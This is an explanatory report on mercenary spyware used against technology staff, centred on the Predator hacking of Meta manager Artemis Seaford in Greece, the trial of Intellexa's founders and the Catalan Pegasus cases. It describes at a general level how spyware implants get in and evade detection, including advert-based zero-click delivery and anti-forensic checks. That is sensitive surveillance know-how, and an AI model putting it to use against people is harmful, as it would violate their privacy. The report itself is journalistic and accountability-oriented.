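# Mercenary spyware aimed at technology company staff and executives

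## What mercenary spyware is and how its use comes to light

Mercenary spyware is software that private companies sell, usually to government agencies, for hacking phones and computers. The best-known products are Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group; Predator, made by the Intellexa consortium; and Graphite, made by Paragon Solutions, which began in Israel and now has an American owner. The company is the vendor, the agency that operates the software is the customer, and the person whose device the agency wants to enter is the target. Most known targets are journalists, activists and politicians. A few worked for technology companies or ran them, including a Meta manager in Greece whose phone was infected with Predator and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, whose case experts still dispute.

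Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools, Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice* reported in April 2026. The estimate for 2023 was 80, according to Arab48's *الاستخبارات البريطانية تحذر من اتساع سوق برمجيات التجسس التجاري* (2026). Not all of those countries necessarily own spyware like Pegasus. Panagiotopoulos explains in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (2026) that officials are counting "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which also include software flaws and hackers for hire.

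The end users of mercenary spyware are typically police forces or intelligence agencies, according to Cyber Exchange's *NCSC invite cyber industry to share views*. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of the market's middlemen, mentions in passing that many of them buy spyware because they cannot build it themselves. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) counts more than 500 entities on the selling side, in over 40 countries. Many vendors sell only through brokers or resellers, which is one reason it can be hard to work out who bought what.

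### What an implant takes, and how it gets in

The implant is the spyware program running on a device, and it can access roughly what the phone's owner can see. End-to-end encryption, which apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use, scrambles messages between phones, but each phone has to unscramble them for display, and the implant can read them there. Predator collects data from messaging apps, calls, emails, locations, screenshots and passwords and sends it to a server in the customer's country, The Hacker News reported from an investigation of leaked Intellexa files. It can also record the room through the microphone and take pictures with the camera. For someone who works at a technology company, the passwords may be the worst loss, because they can open accounts unrelated to the phone.

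A one-click infection requires the target to tap a link, so the operator has to persuade them to do so, while a zero-click infection requires no action by the target. Pegasus is the usual example of a zero-click tool. Predator relied almost exclusively on one-click attacks until Intellexa developed Aladdin, a method described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. With Aladdin, the operator identifies the target's internet address and uses online advertising systems to send it a malicious advert, which appears on a news site or in an app and infects the device when viewed. Two other Intellexa systems, Mars and Jupiter, need the help of the target's mobile operator or internet provider, and insert the infection into the target's internet traffic when the target opens a suitable website.

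Both kinds usually depend on zero-days, software flaws that attackers use before the maker has issued a fix. One flaw is rarely enough. In a 2023 attack on iPhones in Egypt, the first flaw let the attackers run code inside the Safari browser, and two more let them break out of the compartment in which Apple confines it. They could then load a small program to check the phone before going further. Google's threat analysts have documented 70 zero-days since 2021 and tie at least 15 of them to Intellexa, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Zero-days are expensive to find and lose their value once the maker patches them, so customers have a reason to pick targets one at a time, and the choice of any particular target is worth explaining.

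### How a case becomes known

Nobody announces a successful infection. Cases surface by a handful of routes, and the routes differ a good deal in how much they prove.

The strongest evidence comes from the device. An examiner copies the phone's logs and backups and searches them for file names, processes and internet addresses that match earlier infections with the same product. Amnesty International's Security Lab, which investigates spyware, used this method to document the hacking of at least four young activists in Kazakhstan with Pegasus in 2021. Finding no traces is much weaker evidence that a phone was not attacked, because phones overwrite their logs and vendors design their tools to leave little behind. The checking program in the Egyptian attack, for example, had a component called Watcher that monitored the phone for crashes and other odd behaviour and stopped the attack if it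 detected any.

Sometimes investigators find evidence of an attempted attack but not of an infection, either because the traces are gone or because no infection occurred. A human rights lawyer from Balochistan, in Pakistan, received a suspicious WhatsApp link from an unknown number. Amnesty identified it as an attempted Predator attack from the form of the one-time link and the behaviour of the server behind it. The Hacker News reported the finding and the Pakistani government's flat denial. Such a link shows that somebody with access to Predator targeted the lawyer, but it cannot show whether the spyware ever ran.

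Researchers also monitor the vendors' servers from outside. The security company Recorded Future has used this method to identify suspected Predator operators in more than a dozen countries. In 2025 it saw activity linked to customers in Botswana, Egypt, and Trinidad and Tobago stop, one country after another, though these customers may have moved to other servers rather than stopped using Predator. This kind of monitoring is better evidence of who the customers are than of whom they target. Recorded Future judged that Predator was in use in Kazakhstan until at least August 2025, but Amnesty knew of no Predator victim there. Network logs from the target's side can help identify targets, for instance when they record a particular phone contacting a known spyware server.

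Apple, Google and WhatsApp warn account holders who appear to be targets of government-grade spyware. These threat notifications have led to many investigations, but the companies mostly keep the evidence behind them private.

Leaks can also reveal who may have been targeted. In 2021 a group of newspapers reported on a list of up to 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had marked as of interest. TRT World's *Israel warns clients against misuse of cyber exports amid NSO spy scandal* noted that the list included business executives, activists, journalists and politicians. A number's presence on such a list is a reason to examine the phone, but it doesn't prove that anyone attacked it. Leaks of vendors' internal files can reveal more. The leaked Intellexa material, which includes training videos, suggests that the company's staff could connect remotely to the systems of at least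 some customers and see details of operations and of the people targeted. If so, records of who was chosen exist outside the customer's offices too.

Courts can in principle force the release of such records. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, sued NSO over the use of WhatsApp for hacking, and victims in several European countries have also gone to court. Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, describes years of legal battles that have given the victims few answers, with governments citing national security.

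Five grades of evidence follow from all this.

| Grade | What is on record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed infection | Traces on the device, or in network logs, that match a known spyware product | Who the customer was, and why they did it |
| Confirmed targeting | A proven attack attempt, such as a link that leads to a vendor's server | Whether the implant ever ran |
| Suspected infection | Indirect signs, such as an unusual crash log, without a match to a known product | Whether there was an attack at all |
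| Exposure | Proof that a person or network was within reach of a spyware operation, such as a number on a leaked list | Whether anybody tried |
| Bare allegation | A claim without published technical evidence | Nearly everything |

A crash log is the record a phone keeps when a program fails. On its own it supports only suspicion, because both failed attacks and ordinary bugs cause crashes. A threat notification means that the company sending it has seen something, but it also supports only suspicion on its own, because outsiders cannot check what the company saw. Targeting is confirmed when the company publishes what it saw or an independent examiner finds the attempt. Official denials neither strengthen nor weaken a case, since governments deny well-documented cases as readily as weak ones.

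### Targeted for the job, or merely holding it

A confirmed infection does not show why the person was targeted, which is the most important question for technology workers. The spyware customer may have been interested in the victim's employer or work, or in something else, such as their politics, nationality or personal ties. A large technology company employs tens of thousands of people, including exiles, campaigners, former government employees and people married to politicians. Even if security services targeted only such people and had no interest in technology, a few technology employees would still be among the victims.

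If spyware customers target an employee to get the company's information, every colleague with the same access is also at risk, and the employer has to treat spyware as a threat to itself. If they are interested in the employee personally, the risk follows that person from job to job, and colleagues have less reason to worry.

The best evidence of why a customer targeted someone would be the surveillance order, the file opened on the target, or testimony from the officials who asked for the operation, but outsiders almost never get any of these. They have to rely on circumstantial evidence, some of which is quite informative. The operator of a one-click attack chooses bait based on what they know about the target and think the target will tap on. A link disguised as a message about a work project suggests an interest in the target's work, and a link to a story about a party congress suggests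 a political motive, although a competent operator will use whatever works. The same customer's other targets are stronger evidence. An engineer targeted along with forty opposition politicians was probably not chosen for engineering, but the targeting of three engineers from one team would be hard to explain in any other way. Timing helps if the attack coincides with a product launch, a court case or an election. A record of what the operator copied also helps, but one rarely survives.

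Mercenary spyware is used against business people as well as journalists and dissidents. The NCSC said in April 2026 that the range of targets had widened and increasingly included bankers and wealthy executives, according to Mediafax. The French foreign ministry listed businesses among those targeted, along with journalists, political officials and activists. Panagiotopoulos (2026) recounts in *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* that the Italian scandal over Paragon's Graphite, which broke in early 2025, also involved leading business people. However, none of these sources singles out technology staff or explains why any particular person was targeted, and a banker can attract a security service's interest through a merger, a political donation or a divorce.

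### Who may buy, and whom they may target

Israel licenses the export of its companies' spyware, and in December 2021 it issued a new certificate for foreign buyers to sign. TRT World reported that the certificate allows buyers to use the system only against terrorism and "serious crimes", and that expressing an opinion or criticising a state counts as neither. A buyer who breaks the terms risks losing the system. Breaking into an engineer's phone to read an employer's plans would clearly be a breach, but someone would have to discover it before the buyer could be penalised, and the buyer has no reason to disclose it.

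Sellers can also get around export licences. According to Panagiotopoulos's summary of the Atlantic Council study, the vendor Quadream founded a reseller, InReach Technologies, in 2017 to promote its product outside Israel and avoid the European Union's export controls. When Bangladesh bought from Intellexa's circle in 2021, the sale went through a reseller, Passitora, and then a broker, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands.

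Vendors set limits of their own. NSO has long maintained that its customers cannot use Pegasus against phones with American numbers, which begin with +1. Because the limit depends on the phone number, it does not protect an American engineer using a local SIM card abroad. In 2021, Pegasus was found on the iPhones of US State Department employees who worked in Uganda and used foreign numbers. The limit is also NSO's choice, since the company built a version called Phantom that could reach American numbers and demonstrated it to the FBI.

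The United States has done more than any other government to hinder the trade. It has used sanctions, export controls and visa restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In 2021 it restricted American exports to NSO and to Candiru, another Israeli vendor. In March and September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned businesses and seven individuals linked to Intellexa. These measures have had a partial effect at best. Infosecurity Magazine found Intellexa still thriving more than a year later, and at the end of December 2025 the Treasury took three of the seven individuals off its list.

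An executive order that President Biden signed in March 2023 bars US federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government. Agencies may still buy spyware that they judge to pass this test, and the order does not restrict what foreign customers do to Americans' phones. President Trump left the order in place in 2025, but a president can revoke it at any time. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. Officials suspended the contract to review whether it complied with the order, and ICE revived it in 2025 to use Paragon's spyware in drug-trafficking cases.

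American investors have been buying spyware vendors. The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon in late 2024. Integrity Partners, also American, acquired Candiru for $30 million in April 2025, in a deal meant to "bypass US sanctions", according to words quoted by Panagiotopoulos. NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had taken control of it. The effect on oversight is unclear, because American courts and regulators can reach American owners more easily, but those owners are also well placed to lobby. Paragon spent at least $380,000 on a Washington consultancy between 2023 and 2025, and AE Industrial spent $1.1 million on lobbying in 2025 alone.

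The closest thing to an international rulebook comes from the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in 2024. It first produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a voluntary, non-binding code with 27 signatory countries. It then produced guidelines for the industry, which governments adopted on 11 November 2026. Under these guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and keep systems for reporting abuse, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). They should also stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk, and "consider" remedies for victims. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply has to come from governments, which buy these tools and license their export.

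Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, and 14 governments endorsed the text. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists them: Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Israel, where NSO, Paragon and Candiru all began, is not on the list. Ta Nea's *Μια δύσκολη εξίσωση πριν από το Εφετείο για τις υποκλοπές* (2026) points out that Greece takes part in the process but did not sign, a month before an appeal trial over Predator was due to open.

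Supporters see an advantage in starting small. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that earlier cyber diplomacy had involved many states but produced few results, and that drafting the code for states had started debates within governments that had never happened before. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objects that a framework for responsible use accepts the use of these tools and so encourages more of it. Her objection has some force, because the process does not cover hacking tools that governments develop themselves, and its sponsors openly regard some uses of commercial tools as legitimate.

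Civil society groups wanted firmer terms. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, whose side had asked for mandatory kill switches that would let a vendor shut off a customer. Gayatri Khandadhai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wanted enforceable law and a guarantee that victims would learn what had happened to them. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) also calls for a binding framework. Guaranteed notification would probably help a technology employee who suspects an infection more than the rest of the guidelines, because the employee would no longer have to guess about traces and motives. Governments' own compliance is also hard to follow for now. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are acting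 at home, but that there is no clear way to track what they do.

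## The Meta manager hacked with Predator in Greece

Artemis Seaford, a dual Greek and American citizen, worked at Meta from 2020 to the end of 2022 and spent part of that time in Greece. In September 2021 somebody infected her phone with Predator. Keep Talking Greece's *META Manager was hacked with spyware and wiretapped in Greece* reproduces most of the New York Times investigation that made the case public in March 2023, and describes hers as the first known case of an American citizen targeted with such spyware in a European Union country. Forensic examiners confirmed the infection, but nobody has established who ordered it or whether it was related to her job.

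Seaford was a trust and safety manager who worked on cybersecurity policy and dealt with Greek and other European officials. A month after the New York Times story, she told the European Parliament committee investigating spyware that the core of her job had been writing and applying rules against bullying, harassment and organised hate speech. Schmierer and Lutz (2023), in *Geheimdienste nutzen Staatstrojaner und schweigen*, published an unofficial transcript of the hearing, which gives her account at length.

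### From the wiretap to the forensic report

The Greek National Intelligence Service (EYP) was reportedly tapping her phone before the spyware arrived. Two people with direct knowledge of the case told the New York Times that the wiretap began in August 2021 and ran for several months into 2022. Seaford, relying on leaks in the Greek press, told the committee that it began in July 2021 and lasted a year, the longest the law allowed, with six renewals at two-month intervals. (Her count probably includes the original order, since six two-month periods make a year.) Neither account comes from an official disclosure. The newspaper's sources spoke anonymously because the law bars them from discussing EYP operations.

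That September, Seaford booked a Covid-19 vaccination through the government's online platform, which texted her the details just after midnight on the 17th. At 05:31 she received another text with the same details and a link to confirm the appointment. It appeared to come from the state vaccination service, and the link's web address differed from the real one so slightly that she didn't notice. She tapped the link, which led to a Predator infection. Further genuine reminders followed, and she suspected nothing for more than a year.

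In November 2022 Greek news media published a leaked list of alleged Predator targets. The constitutional lawyer Xenophon Kontiadis writes in *Σκάνδαλο υποκλοπών* (2026) that the revelations that month covered dozens of ministers, journalists, opposition politicians, judges and state officials, including the heads of the armed forces and the police. Seaford had found the earlier reports far-fetched until she saw her own name. She was not a public figure, so she reasoned that nobody inventing a list would have thought of including her.

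A name on a leaked list proves little by itself, but she contacted Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, and it tested her phone remotely. Its report, which the New York Times reviewed, found that Predator had infected the phone in September 2021 and remained for at least two months. The examiners could not exclude other infections, or an infection lasting beyond 16 November 2021. Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026) repeats the finding for Seaford and for Thanasis Koukakis, the journalist whose case started the scandal. The two positive tests make the list more credible but do not verify every name on it.

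### Whether the wiretap supplied the bait

Seaford argues from what the sender of the false text must have known. The text gave the right time and place, and it arrived a few hours after one genuine message and a few hours before the next. The sender had apparently read the first genuine message and copied it during the night. A wiretap on her line would have made that easy, because mobile networks carry ordinary text messages without end-to-end encryption. But it would not have exposed the messages in her encrypted apps, which is a reason for someone with a wiretap to want Predator as well.

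When the story broke, she wrote on Twitter that the attackers had "most likely" obtained the private information through the state wiretap, as quoted in gHacks' *Meta's security manager targeted by Greek espionage*. At the hearing a month later, she told the committee that the evidence showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that the state apparatus had enabled the infection, in what she called a single operation. Her earlier wording fits the evidence better, because there are other ways to find out about someone's vaccination appointment.

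She raised one of these explanations herself, that somebody could have had access to the vaccination database, but thought it extremely unlikely. The attacker would have needed to know that she had booked a vaccination, at a time when most people in Greece had already been vaccinated, and the database would not have shown when the reminders went out. Neither objection is decisive, since a person with standing access could have searched for a list of names every day, and a reminder system presumably keeps a schedule somewhere. But this explanation hardly clears the state, which ran the platform. It would mean an insider or a serious breach of a government system.

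Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, a Greek member of the Parliament's centre-right group, also challenged Seaford, saying she was convinced that the Greek state had not done it. She asked whether sophisticated private attackers could have devised a text about the appointment, but did not suggest how they would have learned the details. Seaford's reply concentrated on the order of events. Private attackers might have intercepted her texts, since some surveillance firms sell interception through the signalling links between mobile networks, which does not require the cooperation of the target's own government. An earlier infection of the same phone, which Citizen Lab had not excluded, would also have exposed her texts, but the attacker would then have needed a new link only if the first implant had stopped working.

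The wiretap explanation needs fewer assumptions than any of these. If the press accounts are right, EYP had the necessary access in the right weeks. Other Greek cases also combined a wiretap with Predator. Koukakis had a wiretap and a Predator infection, and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, had a wiretap and an attempted Predator infection. The lawyer Zacharias Kesses, who represents most of the victims who have gone to court, counts 29 people under both kinds of surveillance, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026).

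That number is too large for coincidence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Meta Executive surveilled by Greece* reports that EYP admitted monitoring the calls of 15,475 people, or about one in 700 of the Greek population. If Predator's operators had picked their 87 known targets without regard to EYP's list, the expected overlap would be less than one person. The two operations could still have shared targets without cooperating, because anybody interested in Greek politics would choose many of the same ministers and journalists. Seaford's case, however, suggests that information passed from one operation to the other.

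At least three people who say Predator was used against them work for EYP, and one of them represented the service at NATO from 2014 to 2020. An agency may spy on its own staff, but these cases also fit a theory that Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch politician who drafted the committee's findings, suggested to Seaford. In 't Veld thought it most likely that people in and around the government had used their access to the state's structures for their own ends, and not as part of an official operation. Seaford largely agreed, saying that the operation was formally the state's but did not serve legitimate state purposes. This would explain how a state wiretap could provide information for a spyware attack even if EYP as an institution never bought the spyware.

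### Whether her job was the reason

One obvious possible motive for the hack was Meta's fight against the spyware industry at the time. In December 2021, Meta published a report on seven surveillance companies it had banned from its platforms for activities such as approaching targets under false identities and sending them malicious software. Seaford told the committee that one of them was Cytrox, which makes Predator. Her team worked closely with the investigators behind the report, and she had a small part in its launch.

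She nonetheless told the committee that she doubted the connection. The wiretap began in the summer and the infection in September, months before Meta published anything. The report did not mention her, she gave no briefings about it, and she was not an investigator, so she could not see how an outsider would have linked her to the work. She knew of no other employee of Meta, or of any technology company, among the Greek targets, but said only Meta could answer that conclusively. She also questioned why the Greek intelligence service would have tapped her phone first, even if a spyware company had wanted to know what Meta was doing.

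Asimakopoulou suggested instead that Seaford might have "stepped on someone's toes" while Meta was investigating a company, or that somebody connected with the company might have passed on her name. Asimakopoulou also thought an attack would make more sense after a damaging report, but this attack came before the report.

The rest of the suggestion fits the dates better than Seaford allowed. An investigation of seven companies takes months, so Meta was probably well into it by September 2021, and a company under investigation gains more from spying before publication than afterwards. But there is no evidence that Cytrox or anybody else knew of Seaford's role. Nor could a spyware company's grievance explain a state wiretap unless the company and people in the state were working together, which Asimakopoulou wanted to rule out.

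Seaford also had regular dealings with Greek officials, and her team helped decide what Meta would remove from its platforms. This part of her job received less attention at the hearing, but somebody in Greek politics might have wanted to know about either. Her argument from the date of the spyware report does not address this possible motive. However, no evidence supports it, and the absence of other Meta employees among the known targets counts against it.

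In 't Veld raised another possible motive. In March 2021, a few months before the surveillance started, a women's magazine had published Seaford's account of sexism and harassment in Greece, including harassment by a politician. In 't Veld wondered whether a man had panicked about his reputation, or whether a rival had hoped to use the story against him. Seaford said she had combined several experiences and had not described any particular person. She could not rule out either explanation but, if anything, thought it more likely that someone powerful had read the article and hoped she knew something damaging about his political opponents. She also said that many of the women caught up in the scandal seemed to be involved because of a husband, a partner or a man's interest in them.

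The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* describes Seaford as an adviser to Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the European Parliament. That would point to a political motive, but it may well be a mistake, because the other accounts identify her only by her work at Meta.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting with spyware of Meta employee who holds U.S. and Greek citizenship* (2023) describes the motive as unclear, and it still is. The bait is weak evidence of motive, because a vaccination has nothing to do with Meta or politics and the attacker seems to have used whatever the texts offered. The other targets are better evidence, since they come overwhelmingly from Greek politics, journalism and the state, and Seaford said her main connection to them was that she was Greek. The operators therefore more likely than not chose her for some reason other than her employer.

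Predator was on the phone of a Meta security policy manager until at least 16 November 2021, a few weeks before Meta published its report on Predator's maker. If she discussed the upcoming report on that phone, the spyware's operators could have learned about it. No public evidence shows whether they did.

### The government's denials and the closed investigations

The wider scandal surfaced in March 2022, when Koukakis discovered that his phone had been infected. That summer, Androulakis discovered an attempt to infect his. In August 2022 the head of EYP and the prime minister's general secretary both resigned. EYP reported directly to the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, who said he had not known about the surveillance of Androulakis and had no duty to know.

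The government has admitted to wiretaps but has always denied any involvement with the spyware. Its spokesman at the time of the Seaford story, Giannis Oikonomou, told the New York Times that the Greek authorities had "at no time acquired or used" Predator. He said the courts were investigating its alleged use by non-governmental parties. Several organisations treat the state's responsibility as settled. Human Rights Watch's *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026) states that the intelligence service targeted dozens of people with Predator, and the Council on Foreign Relations names the service as the operator in Seaford's case. They may be right, but no court has found this, and forensic traces on a phone identify the product rather than the customer.

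Seaford had little chance of finding out for herself. She filed a criminal complaint in Athens in March 2023, the fourth person known to have done so, and asked the telecommunications privacy authority whether EYP had tapped her phone. Under the law of December 2022, a target must wait at least three years for an answer. She told the committee that most members of the panel deciding such requests would be the officials who approve the wiretaps. She also said the government had removed the earlier right to be notified just as the scandal broke. Kontiadis dates that amendment to March 2021, a year before Koukakis discovered the spyware, so the timing looks less suspicious than she suggested, though the amendment still took that right away from her.

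The December 2022 law also banned the private sale and use of spyware. Asimakopoulou presented it as one of Europe's first laws against Predator. Seaford complained that it barely addressed what the government itself could do.

The criminal inquiry into the state ended without charges in July 2024. Achilleas Zisis, a deputy prosecutor at the Supreme Court, completed a preliminary examination on 25 July and concluded that nobody had committed espionage or any other offence beyond those already before the courts. A prosecutor made this decision and no judge tried the matter, although Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) says the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing. Zisis issued a further finding in January 2025, and the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor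 took the same position in April 2026.

Requests to reopen the file continued, including from former prime minister Antonis Samaras. In November 2026 the current chief prosecutor, Evangelos Bakelas, rejected a complaint by Giannis Papadopoulos, a serving EYP officer whose phone was targeted while he was handling classified information. According to the order, as quoted by Dnews, Bakelas held that the pending appeal prevented a second prosecution of the same people for the same acts, and that Papadopoulos had missed the three-month limit for a complaint about unlawful access. On espionage, he held that a victim's position as a state official was not enough to show that anyone had obtained a state secret. The order does not establish who controlled Predator, who saw the material or where it went, which Papadopoulos had wanted to know.

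### The convictions and the victim counts

The people tried were on the selling side, and an Athens court convicted four of them on 26 February 2026. Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, founded Intellexa. Sara Hamou is his former wife and business partner, Felix Bitzios was a shareholder and deputy administrator of the company, and Yiannis Lavranos owned Krikel, the Greek firm allegedly used to buy Predator. The court found them guilty of interfering with personal data systems, violating the confidentiality of communications and gaining unlawful access to information systems. It tried them in their absence, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Суд Греции заочно приговорил бывшего офицера АМАНа к 126 годам тюрьмы*.

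The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months in prison. They would serve eight years because the law on misdemeanours limits how much of a combined sentence a court can enforce, according to To Vima's *Greece wiretapping case appeal set for December 2026*. The court suspended the sentences until the appeal. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told ICIJ, in *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), that this was the first time a court had convicted a mercenary spyware executive and sentenced him to prison.

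According to the judge, the defendants were not mere suppliers but acted on a joint decision, "together with other accomplices", and themselves gained access to the victims' data and conversations. He did not publicly name a customer. The prosecutor wanted further inquiries, and the court sent the trial record to the Athens prosecutor's office. One inquiry concerned the owner of a prepaid card used to buy and send infected texts to Androulakis and others. The prosecutor said the owner had not convincingly explained how the card came to be used. This inquiry might help identify the people who ran the operation, which the convictions have not done.

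Reports of the verdict give very different numbers of victims. The best-supported figure is 87, the number of phones for which the court convicted the four defendants. The opposition's proposal for a parliamentary inquiry also concerned 87 verified targetings of individuals, according to the Greek Parliament's minutes for 22 May 2026. The court counted 82 of the 87 as attempts and only five as completed hacks: those of Koukakis, Seaford and three people who had tapped a link.

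The Cypriot newspaper Politis reports that the prosecution originally charged those three cases as attempts. The court raised them to completed offences because the victims had tapped the links. The taps are reasonable evidence of a hack, but weaker than the forensic matches for Koukakis and Seaford, since a tap does not always lead to an infection.

Politis says that in the same judgment the court examined 116 acts. The court ended the prosecution for unlawful access in 108 instances because that offence requires a complaint from the victim, and those victims had not filed one in time. It accepted seven complaints. These figures add up to 115, one short of 116, and both totals are well above 87. The most likely explanation is that some people used more than one line or received more than one message, but the press reports don't explain the difference.

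| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 15,475 | People whose calls EYP admitted monitoring by ordinary wiretap |
| 116 | Acts that the court examined, according to Politis |
| 108 | Victims without a timely complaint, for whom the court ended the charge of unlawful access |
| More than 90 | Public figures targeted, a rounded press figure that Citizen Lab also uses |
| 87 | Phones covered by the convictions |
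| 82 | Attempted hacks among the 87 |
| 29 | People under both a wiretap and Predator surveillance, according to the victims' lawyer |
| 5 | Completed hacks among the 87 |
| 2 | Phones that Citizen Lab examined and publicly confirmed as infected, those of Koukakis and Seaford |

News reports can blur the difference between attempted and successful infections. *Athens court convicts four over Greece spyware saga*, an AFP story published by Courthouse News Service, reports that the defendants tapped the phones of more than 90 people. According to the court's figures, most of the targets never opened the link they received. Seaford was among the much smaller number whose phones were infected.

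### Dilian's claim that he sold to the state

Dilian rejects the verdict and told ICIJ that it could not be reconciled with the evidence. According to Ta Nea's *Predator* (2026), he has sued one of Kesses's clients for defamation in Israel. He says in the court filing that he sold Predator lawfully to state authorities in Greece, which contradicts the Greek government's defence. Ta Nea learned of this from a post by Kesses, the opposing lawyer, and the case had not yet been heard.

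Dilian has said similar things elsewhere, which gives the report some independent support. Kontiadis writes that after the conviction Dilian publicly threatened the government with documents proving a sale to the Greek state, and in June 2026 spoke of a possible Greek Watergate. In November his lawyers sent warning letters to Koukakis, to a Cypriot journalist and to a Cypriot member of parliament. In them he denied spying on anybody and said he had only traded lawfully with state authorities.

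He has an obvious interest in this version. If the customer was a state agency that bought the product legally, responsibility for the hacking moves from the seller to the buyer, and the threat of disclosure may help him before an appeal. The government and the man who sold Predator contradict each other on whether Greece bought it. A contract or an invoice would largely settle the question, but he has not published the documents. *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο της υπόθεσης των υποκλοπών* (iefimerida, 2026) reported on 14 July that Kesses had used the filing in another request to reopen the archived case. Prosecutors have so far refused all such requests. Kesses also says that Intellexa staff left digital traces in a classified document on cooperation between two secret services, and that a company vehicle was inside one of EYP's most secret facilities. If a court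 accepted either claim, the denial of any dealings with the company would be hard to maintain.

Dilian was previously charged over surveillance in Cyprus. In 2019 he showed Forbes magazine a van belonging to his Cyprus company, WiSpear, that could intercept phone communications within 500 metres. The Cypriot authorities seized the van, and the data protection commissioner later fined the company €925,000 for collecting device and network identifiers from thousands of people at Larnaca airport. In February 2022 Cyprus's attorney general's office dropped the charges against Dilian and the other individuals. The company pleaded guilty to 42 charges and paid a further €76,000. Cyprus's anti-corruption authority is now preparing to re-examine the affair, including the decision to drop the charges.

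The United States acted against Dilian before Greece did. The Commerce Department put Intellexa on its export blacklist in July 2023, and the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and Bitzios in 2024. The Treasury took Hamou off its list two months before the Athens court convicted her, but Dilian remained on it. In May 2024, after the first round of Treasury sanctions, a Predator customer hacked the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist. Amnesty's Security Lab later confirmed the attack.

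### The hearings still to come

In July 2026 Seaford and seven other victims sued the four convicted defendants, and others described in the judgment as involved, for a total of €7.6 million in damages. Florou (2026), in *Αγωγή 7,6 εκατ. ευρώ από οκτώ θύματα σε καταδικασθέντες και εμπλεκόμενους*, lists the other claimants as Koukakis and another journalist, two lawyers, a former head of the police forensic directorate and two EYP employees. The claimants describe themselves as hostages of a kind, since they cannot know who will use the stolen material, or when. They also accuse the defendants of building a pyramid of companies across at least eight jurisdictions, which made money hard to trace. An Athens court will hear the case on 7 April 2027.

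The criminal appeal comes first, and a three-judge court in Athens has listed it for 11 December 2026. The court will re-examine the evidence from the first trial. If it upholds the convictions, the defendants will have to serve the eight years, according to To Vima. Supporters of the prosecution fear that a delay could let the statute of limitations run out on some of the offences. Dnews reported a rumour on 1 December that a strike over the budget vote might postpone the hearing, but it appeared in a political gossip column and deserves little weight. Dnews' *Greek Supreme Court Decision Complicates Predator Defendants’ Position Ahead of Appeal* argues that Bakelas's November order makes the defendants' task harder because it relies on the existing convictions. That seems overstated, since the order adds no evidence and does not bind the appeal judges.

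A separate case on the same day may matter more for establishing motive. Koukakis has asked the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, to make EYP tell him why it tapped his phone. About eight months ago, the court ordered EYP to produce the file, but Kontiadis did not know whether the agency had complied. If Koukakis wins, Seaford would have a precedent for demanding the reasons for her own wiretap.

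## Confirmed attacks on software developers and security company staff

Seaford was the only technology employee known among the Greek targets, but attackers targeted several technical people in each of two other operations. In 2019 and 2020, someone used Pegasus and Candiru's spyware against people connected with digital voting software in Catalonia. In June 2023, Kaspersky, a Moscow cybersecurity company, disclosed that attackers had infected the iPhones of several dozen employees. The Kaspersky case is the clearer example of an attack on a company, although the spyware may not have come from a commercial vendor.

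### The voting software group in Catalonia

The Catalan cases came to light after WhatsApp fixed a flaw in 2019 that Pegasus operators had exploited and warned 1,400 users, including Catalan politicians and activists. Citizen Lab then began a wider investigation with local civil society groups. Its report *CatalanGate* (2022) identifies at least 65 people targeted or infected with spyware, nearly all of them pro-independence politicians, activists and lawyers, or their staff and relatives. Examiners confirmed infections in 51 of the 63 people targeted with Pegasus.

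Five of the 65 had built, advised on or promoted software for voting and public participation. Four of them were linked through Vocdoni, a digital voting system designed to resist censorship. Òmnium Cultural, one of the main organisations supporting independence, used it for its internal elections.

| Person | Work | Pegasus | Candiru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordi Baylina | Technology lead at Polygon; adviser to Vocdoni | At least 26 attempts and 8 infections | None reported |
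| Joan Matamala | Bookseller; founder of a foundation that promotes open-source participation software | At least 16 infections | Infection |
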